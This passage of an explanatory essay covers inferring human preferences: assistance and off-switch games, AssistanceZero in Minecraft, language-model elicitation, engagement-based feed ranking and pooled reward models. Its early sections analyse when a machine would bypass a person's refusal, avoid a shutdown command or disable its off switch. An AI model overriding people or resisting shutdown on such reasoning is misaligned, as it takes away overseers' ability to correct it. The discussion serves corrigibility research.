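If asking a question lowers the payoff by 1 unit, the assistant should ask in the first two cases but not in the third. When nearly everyone wants the same thing, population-level information can replace the question. In the bottom row, an unreliable answer has no value because a refusal would more probably be a slip than a real objection, so the assistant should enrol her even if she says no.

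### The off switch

An off switch also lets the person answer a question, but the answer is binding. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a machine three options. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful. The advantage is the value of a reliable answer, which is 3 units at 85% in the pension example, and it shrinks towards zero as the machine becomes more certain. An uncertain machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even if nobody has told it to value obedience.

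People make mistakes, though. At 98%, with a worker who answers wrongly 10% of the time, obeying her answer is worth 8.78 units and enrolling her without asking is worth 9.4, so the assistant does better by bypassing her. When the machine's estimate of an action's value follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the estimate, E[π′] is how steeply, on average, the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement favour waiting. The paper's example of the opposite is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

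Later work generalized the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the machine's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms that, under several kinds of limited human rationality, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

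A machine can be too uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who knows from market research how customers' wants vary, and whose machine gets a noisy indication of what each customer wants. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched that evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The analysis assumes that the machine can learn only from the person's decision about the switch. With another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

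### When the true reward is not among the hypotheses

The theorem depends on the machine's distribution being right. Suppose the pension assistant assumes that a pension is worth either 10 units or 2 to the worker. It must then treat any refusal as a mistake, and will enrol her however often she says no.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a similar failure. A risky action is worth 2 to the person if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with equal probability. A safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's reward function, so that it values the risky action at 54 when θ = 1. A faulty machine assigns the risky action a higher value whatever θ is, so it has no reason to obey an instruction to stop. In one game in twenty, the machine is faulty and θ = 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average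 by 2.5. The person can't gain more than 2 in any game, so they do better not to use the machine at all.

If the designers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the average becomes 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the place where the command works, a faulty one will do so. A large reward for shutting down leads even a sound machine to shut itself down. Another repair is to give the machine the reward it would have received by continuing, but this works only if avoiding the switch reduces its reward at least slightly, since the machine will avoid the switch for even a small gain. Carey argues that because a shutdown button is for cases in which everything else has failed, its guarantee should depend on one small, verified component rather than on a correct account of everything people might value.

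Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a milder error, in which the robot's model of the person's preferences has the wrong features. Their simulated robot took orders from a person who sometimes gave the wrong one. It could disobey if it inferred that the person would prefer something else. With a correct model, it did better than a blindly obedient robot. When its model lacked some of the features the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than the blindly obedient robot. When its model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it needed to but still did better.

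They advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to have the robot obey its first orders while it tests its model. Almost every order, taken on its own, should be the best choice under some reward function the robot can represent. If many orders aren't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. When the simulated robot used ten orders for this test, it did better if features were missing and no worse if none were.

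Both measures help, but Carey points out that a system protected against some errors can still resist correction when it has others. Extra features help only if they include the missing one, and the test could miss a mistake that matters only in situations the first orders didn't cover. Making the machine uncertain about more things still leaves other assumptions that could be wrong. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, the machine is uncertain about both a person's tastes and their errors, but it is given the distributions that both come from.

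### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games, because the machine must plan for every combination of what the person might want and how they might respond. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they could still solve only small problems.

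*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. The assistant earns a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and loses one when either gets it wrong. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant trains on houses that other people designed, so it learns what houses tend to look like before it works with a new person.

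A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training almost every block it placed was wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from choosing what to do. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and it uses these predictions to search through possible moves.

Training also required a simulated person, and the assistant's performance depended heavily on which simulation was used. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. After five minutes, the real builders had finished 42% of a house on average, while simulated builders that pursued the goal almost optimally had finished at least 96%. A simulation that combined planning with imitation of the recordings reached 44%. Assistants trained with the near-optimal builders performed worst, so a poor model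 of how people choose can make an assistant less useful even when it can interact with them.

The comparison included an assistant that predicted the person's next action, much as autocomplete does, and one that also imitated an expert human helper. Sixteen people built the same house alone and with three of the assistants, one at a time and in varying order, and rated how helpful each assistant was.

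| Assistant | Simulated person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Rating from real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the next action | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The real builders also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had made the walls too high and the builder removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. But everyone in the study had a plan in front of them, so the results don't show how well the method would work for someone who hasn't decided what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare the method with training on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because a single move in Minecraft is hard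 to rate. They suggest training chatbots through assistance games in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an efficient method can guarantee when a person and an assistant play repeatedly while both are still learning. Their algorithms eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about hard computational problems is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and an assistant may do much better in ordinary cases. The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm, which few people would do.

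### Asking in ordinary language

Language models can ask about almost anything without a designer listing the possible goals first. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, question people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for the person to judge.

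The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a description of their preferences or labelled existing examples instead of being questioned. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. The researchers measured how much probability it gave to the person's actual answer and how quickly this improved during the conversation. Questioning beat people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed counted. The yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, although the difference for the bread question could have been chance. People found questioning no more tiring than writing.

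A concrete case can reveal a preference that someone leaves out of a general rule. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, the written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than when it knew nothing about the person, though this may be noise. GATE doesn't calculate the value of each question. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions and ended the questioning after five minutes.

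### Serving more than one person

When each person has their own assistant, other people's data can improve the assistant's starting distribution without otherwise changing the game. But if several people share one machine, the people and the machine no longer share a single reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing aims only as a possible extension, but their office-supplies example illustrates the difficulty.

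Suppose two people share the machine, one with θ = 0.4 and one with θ = 0.8, and it maximises the sum of their rewards. It should make 90 paperclips, worth 36 to the first person and 72 to the second. But if the first person behaves as though paperclips were worthless, the machine makes 90 staples. These are worth 54 to the first person and 18 to the second, so the total falls from 108 to 72. Teaching the machine helps both players when it serves only one person, but when two people share it, each has a reason to mislead it. Even if both are honest, their choices alone don't show how to weigh one person's wants against the other's.

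### When helping changes what someone wants

The original game also assumes that θ stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant may know exactly what she wanted both times and still not know what to do.

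Choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences is like choosing between two people's preferences, except that the assistant can affect the later preferences. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would change him, and he would then rate each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time of each exposure, it should convert him whenever it expects more than two exposures. Using only his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob already believes the theories, the system will keep showing them to him and never help him change his mind.

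Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such cases. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations. They also pointed out that the same numbers could describe a change most people would welcome, so no one can tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allowed preferences to change between rounds, but only in ways that don't depend on the interaction. They proved that when the changes do depend on it, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn.

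Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had shifted people's judgements, and found no difference between people it had questioned and people who had written descriptions. That is reassuring for a five-minute conversation, but Alice might use her assistant for years. When she told it to refuse her later requests, she was trying to settle in advance which of her preferences should count. Her assistant still has to decide whether she may change her mind, and it can't decide that just by inferring more accurately what she wants at either time.

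## Inferring wants from the behaviour of millions: social media feeds

Alice's assistant can ask her what she meant, but a social media feed constantly infers what each user wants, almost always without asking. It relies on revealed preference: when someone clicks on a post, watches it or replies to it, the feed counts that as a sign that they wanted to see it.

### How a feed scores a post

A feed gathers posts that it could show, predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways, and combines the predictions using a set of weights. X, formerly Twitter, describes these steps in the code it published in 2026. Other platforms also predict viewing time. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists some earlier weights, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. With only those three reactions, a post's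 score would be

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply)

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255. For a post insulting the party they vote for, the chances are 4%, 1% and 4%, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.57. The feed puts the insulting post first, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

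If we read the score as an estimate of what the user wants, the weights are its choice model. These weights treat a reply, even an angry one, as equal to 27 likes in showing what the user wants. Passive signals have a similar problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that a feed that rewards pausing over a post will promote things people can't help staring at.

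### Filling the gaps with other people's behaviour

Even a heavy user has seen almost none of the posts a feed could show them. Collaborative filtering uses the reactions of people who have behaved similarly to predict how the user would react to the rest. This table shows the percentage of each video that each of three people watched.

| User | Bread baking | Knife skills | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
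| Dana | 90 | Not seen | 10 |
| Ben | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| Chloe | 10 | 20 | 90 |

On the two videos that Dana has seen, her figures differ from Ben's by 10 points on average and from Chloe's by 80. A simple method might therefore give Ben a weight of 0.9 and Chloe a weight of 0.2. It would predict that Dana will watch (0.9 × 90 + 0.2 × 20)/1.1, or about 77%, of the knife skills video. If Dana were new, the best guess would be the plain average of 55%. The method uses Dana's own record only to set the weights, and the figures it averages are Ben's and Chloe's. Real feeds use neural networks and data from millions of users, but their predictions about one person depend on population data in the same way.

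Predictions made this way also carry over any bad habits that similar users share. If most people who watch baking videos in bed watch a third one and regret it, their records will still lead the feed to offer Dana a third.

### Impulsive and reflective preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can see only what they do. They compare it to a party host who notices an empty crisp bowl and refills it when the guests were hoping someone would take it away, though refilling a salad bowl would probably have been right.

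In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. The impulsive self wants another item with probability p, and whenever it does, the user carries on without considering whether to leave. They call p the content's "moreishness". The reflective self knows all this when it decides whether to visit the platform.

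An average visit starts with 1/(1 − q) items that interest the reflective self, each with a net benefit of v − W. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. Therefore,

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
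| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average visit from five items to eight, but one makes the user better off and the other makes them worse off. A platform that measured only the length of visits couldn't tell which change it had made. If it kept increasing the feed's moreishness, visits would lengthen until they reached ten items, at which point the user would gain nothing from coming. With any further increase, the user would stop visiting, and the platform would have had no warning from its engagement figures.

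Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching for longer than one short video that answers their question. Moreish content isn't always bad either, since the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, but a platform can't tell from the length of visits whether either condition holds.

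The platform could learn more by asking a sample of users how satisfied they were after a visit. In the model, once visits are long enough, satisfaction rises with their length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater. This approach treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

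In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then viewed all of these tweets in random order and reported the emotions in each one, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

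The chronological feed already reflects users' choices about whom to follow, so the comparison isolates what the algorithm adds. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
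| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the algorithm's average tweet was angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

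Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. By that measure they preferred the algorithm, but when asked, they preferred its choices only slightly overall and liked its political choices less than those in the chronological feed. The overall gain of 0.06 is small, given that the algorithm predicted each user's reactions in detail and the alternative just sorted tweets by time.

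Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was happier than the algorithm's and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan. It was less partisan almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the user's opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. After reading it, users' feelings about the two sides were not significantly different from those after reading the algorithm's feed.

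People may want to hear less from their political opponents, even on reflection. If so, a feed that inferred their wants perfectly would still leave them with a one-sided view of politics. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and did not become more one-sided. All of these feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so ranking all of a platform's posts this way might have different effects.

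In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) traced part of the gap to particular kinds of engagement. They asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted among those posts.

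Likes and reposts correlated fairly well with users' stated values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies had almost no correlation with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to disagree. If so, a feed that gives replies up to 27 times the weight of likes would learn to show people what they object to. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

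### Experiments that changed the feed

An audit can't show how a feed affects people over time. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on wellbeing. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it didn't significantly change their opinions.

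One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. If so, the list of accounts someone follows partly reflects what the algorithm showed them earlier, and a feed that treats the list as independent evidence of what they want is partly learning from its own earlier output.

Two other experiments used browser extensions to re-rank people's feeds without the platforms' help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much political hostility 1,256 X users saw for a week. Those who saw less became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw less hostility also reported less anger while browsing, by about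 5 points out of 100. Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger test with 9,386 people over six months. They compared the ordinary feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X with five new ranking methods, such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. On average, the new methods narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X casts some doubt on the idea that platforms have already found the most engaging ranking, though the extension used in the test worked only on desktop computers.

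Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly with the two methods that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues chose posts for their likely effect on society, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a feed that was better at finding what they want.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a test closer to that question. For seven days, a short-video platform used questionnaire answers to help rank videos for a small share of its traffic. Watch time and time in the app both rose, so a platform can use stated preferences without losing engagement. Users' explicit feedback also improved, which is better evidence that they benefited, because watch time would also rise if the feed became harder to stop watching.

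Users can also set the ranking themselves. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, built a tool for this on the social network Bluesky and had ten people compare three versions. Being able to check what their settings had done and fix the results mattered more than how many controls they had. The study was too small to show how much better such a feed would be. Most people may never write their own rules, but they can adopt someone else's. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are available, some with tens of thousands of users.

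### The case for behavioural data

Behavioural data costs almost nothing to collect and covers nearly everything a user does on the platform, while surveys cover very little. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a research news service whose readers rarely answered its weekly surveys, even though the researchers kept them short. People who do answer may say what they think they ought to want.

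People also leave things out when they describe their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 people said they preferred with those they clicked on. Most people (77%) had listed the category they clicked on most. But on average, only 23% of the categories a person had listed or clicked on were in both groups. A feed that used only the lists would miss many articles that people choose to read. Some of those clicks may have been impulsive, though, so the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the lists or the clicks are closer to what people want.

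More behavioural data helps a feed predict what people will do, but a billion angry replies are no better evidence than a thousand that people want to see the posts that provoked them. Even a small survey can help a platform interpret such replies. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can help keep users.

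Suppose a survey found that replying to a post is no better a sign of wanting to see it than reposting it, and the platform cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 1. The holiday photo would then score 0.13 and the insult 0.07, so the photo would come first. Survey answers from a few thousand people could correct the ranking for millions of others. The new weight would be wrong for someone who enjoys political arguments, but this would be hard to tell from their replies alone, because people who hate the arguments reply too.

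## One reward model for everyone or one for each user

Chatbot developers ask people what they want more directly than social media companies do, but they mostly don't ask the people who will use the chatbot. Raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer pools these choices and uses them to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers in the raters' place, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) points out that a few thousand raters can shape the answers billions of people receive.

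### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

The approach dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a good answer.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

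P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, so a lead of one point predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. During training, each comparison adds a penalty of

ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point less. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, and the network can then score answers nobody has rated.

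The formula has a single r for all raters, so when 73% of them choose A, it treats everyone as slightly preferring A and sometimes choosing B by mistake. The same split could also arise if 73% would always choose A and 27% would always choose B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training a reward model in that case both estimates preferences and combines conflicting ones, as a voting rule does. The developer may not know which rule it follows.

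### How pooling loses the strength of preferences

Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit and 49% prefer answer B by 10 units. On average, A is worse by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1 = 4.39 units. But if raters always choose the answer they prefer, A gets 51% of the choices, and a single reward model fitted to those choices gives A the higher score. The choices would be the same if the 49% preferred B by 1,000 units.

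Real raters sometimes choose the option they like less. They do this more often when their preference is weak, so their mistakes give some information about how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people who prefer A by 1 unit still choose B 27% of the time, while people who prefer B by 10 units almost never choose A. If the two groups are about the same size, A would get about 37% of the choices, and B would correctly come first.

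Slips don't help if the mild majority is larger. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit. That option gets at least 51% of the choices no matter how strongly the other 30% object, because someone who rejects it every time can't reject it more often. The harm to the minority can therefore grow without limit while the reward model keeps favouring the same option.

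Aouad and colleagues also worked out how much influence each rater has, assuming that a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the differences between the answers follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, pooling weights each rater by p(1 − p), averaged over the comparisons, where p is the probability that the rater chooses a given answer. The people with the firmest views therefore count least. The weight is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random, 0.20 for someone who chooses their favourite 73% of the time, and 0.01 for someone who does so 99% of the time.

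But raters can make firm choices because they are careful, as well as because they feel strongly. If a developer gave firm raters more weight, careful people would gain influence along with those who had the most at stake.

### How pooling can overrule a majority

Pooling can also change the order of the answers, even when every rater chooses without error. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

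| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B has the highest average, although most raters prefer A. Ranking options by their average win rate, or how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that Bradley-Terry reward models trained on pooled comparisons follow this rule, given unlimited comparisons and a network flexible enough to assign any scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics through several earlier rediscoveries.

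Training is complete when no small change to any one score reduces the total penalty. At that point, the formula gives each answer the same average win rate as it has in the data. Under the formula, a higher score always means a higher average win rate, so ranking the answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by their average win rate in the data.

However, the scores only have to match the averages. In this example, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They reproduce all three averages but imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

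Training the chatbot can magnify such an error. The standard method multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving an answer by exp(k × score) and then rescales, where k sets how strongly training favours high scores. At k = 1, B's lead of 0.31 multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 1.4. At k = 10, it multiplies the ratio by more than 20.

B may be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority supports. Its critics reply that it rewards bland answers. We can't tell whether A or B would serve people better overall without knowing how strongly they feel.

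The winner also depends on which other answers the raters happened to see, which is harder to defend. If C had never come up, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. If the raters had seen four slightly different wordings of A, along with B and C, each version of A would have won 54% of its comparisons and B only 52%, counting versions of A as tied with each other. This could easily happen, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) notes that even unlimited data doesn't remove the dependence on how the alternatives were sampled.

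Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before they train the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which would put A first. But it treats a 51% majority and a unanimous one alike, so it discards even more information about disagreement.

### Repairs that keep one model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a fix called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. Suppose half of all raters would score one answer at 4 and the other half at −4, while everyone would score a second answer at 0. An ordinary reward model scores both at about 0. But if everyone would score a third answer at 1, half of the raters would rank the first answer above it and none would rank the second above it. If everyone would score the third answer at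 −1 instead, half would still rank the first above it, and all would rank the second above it.

| Answer | Wins against a rival at −1 | Wins against a rival at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 4 and −4 | 52% | 48% |
| Score of 0 from everyone | 73% | 27% |

People choose the divisive answer about as often whichever answer it is compared with, so the model can infer that opinions about it vary widely. A developer can then have the chatbot avoid answers with a wide spread of opinion, or judge each answer by the low end of its range. When Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the chatbot became harder to trick into giving harmful answers. For ordinary questions, this caution could make a chatbot even blander, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the low end.

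Aouad and colleagues developed the sign estimator, which changes only the penalty used in training. The usual penalty pushes the network to match the percentage of raters who chose each answer. When people differ, there may be no set of scores that matches all the percentages, and the closest fit can put answers in the wrong order, as it did with A and B. The sign estimator's penalty depends only on whether the network scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. In the three-answer example, it would put A first.

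Aouad and colleagues prove that the resulting order matches people's average preferences if individual differences are symmetric. For every person who likes an answer a certain amount more than average, someone else must like it that much less than average. The majority and the average then always favour the same answer. Economists often make this assumption, but it excludes a mild majority facing a passionate minority, so the sign estimator would still get the example with the 70% majority wrong.

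To test the method on a population with known average preferences, the researchers used 200 digital twins, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over the other in each of 43,834 pairs. Rewards fitted to these estimates were treated as the twins' true preferences. The usual method disagreed with the twins' average preferences on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8%. Sorting the twins into two groups, each with its own reward model, also improved on the usual method, but by less than the sign estimator did. Three or five groups worked less well than two.

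The twins' estimated probabilities of preferring an answer differed by only 10 percentage points on average, and real people may well disagree more. When the researchers exaggerated the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew. The differences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But since a language model produced all the preferences, we can't tell from this test whether disagreements between real raters are close enough to symmetric.

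### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

No change to the penalty could solve the problem in general, because anonymous comparisons don't determine people's average preferences. For example, everyone in one population might be indifferent between A and B, while in another, about 68% prefer A by 1 unit and 32% prefer B by 10, so B is better by about 2.5 units on average. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, choices in both populations would split evenly between A and B, and more data would only confirm that split.

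A developer could tell the two populations apart by asking each rater the same question twice. Indifferent people would repeat their first choice 50% of the time, while people in the second population would do so about 73% of the time. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who knows only that two judgements came from the same rater can partly correct for differences between people. Their results concern methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

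A complete correction needs far more information. Shirali and colleagues divide people into types with similar preferences and assume that someone of every type judges every pair. Their method learns only from the pairs on which all the types agree. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how these unanimous choices can be enough to recover the sum of the types' preferences. If one type prefers A by 1 unit and another prefers B by 2, both choose A about 8.7% of the time and both choose B about 23.7% of the time. The ratio of these figures is about 0.37, or exp(−1), and −1 is the sum of the two preferences for A (1 − 2). The same relationship holds for any number of types.

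But the two types disagree about 68% of the time, and the method discards all of those comparisons. With ten types that each chose at random, only about one comparison in 500 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that any method of this kind that uses the discarded comparisons is inconsistent, meaning that it may give the wrong answer however much data it has. They say developers can avoid both discarding data and risking a wrong answer by training individual reward models and then averaging them, but this takes considerably more training and storage.

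They also argue that an average is the right target for a single chatbot. Comparisons can show how much more someone wants one answer than another, but not how satisfied that person would be with either. A rule such as making the least satisfied user as satisfied as possible therefore has no definite result, and Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted averages avoid this difficulty. Equal weights are the natural choice, but choosing them is a judgement about fairness that the comparisons can't justify.

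### How a personal reward model works

Once a developer has individual reward models, it can also use them separately and give each person the answers that suit them. Few users would make thousands of comparisons, so personal reward models share most of their parts. A common form is

rᵢ(y) = θᵢ₁f₁(y) + θᵢ₂f₂(y) + … + θᵢₖfₖ(y)

Here f₁ to fₖ score features of an answer y and are the same for everyone. The network learns them from all users' choices together. The numbers θᵢ₁ to θᵢₖ are the weights user i gives to the features, and there may be only a few.

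Suppose the features are detail and warmth. One answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and another scores 0 and 2. Maya's weights are 0.2 for detail and 0.7 for warmth, so she prefers the warm answer by 1.4 − 0.4 = 1 unit. Omar's weights are 1 and 0, so he prefers the detailed answer by 2 units. If a developer averaged their weights, the reward model would score the detailed answer higher for both of them.

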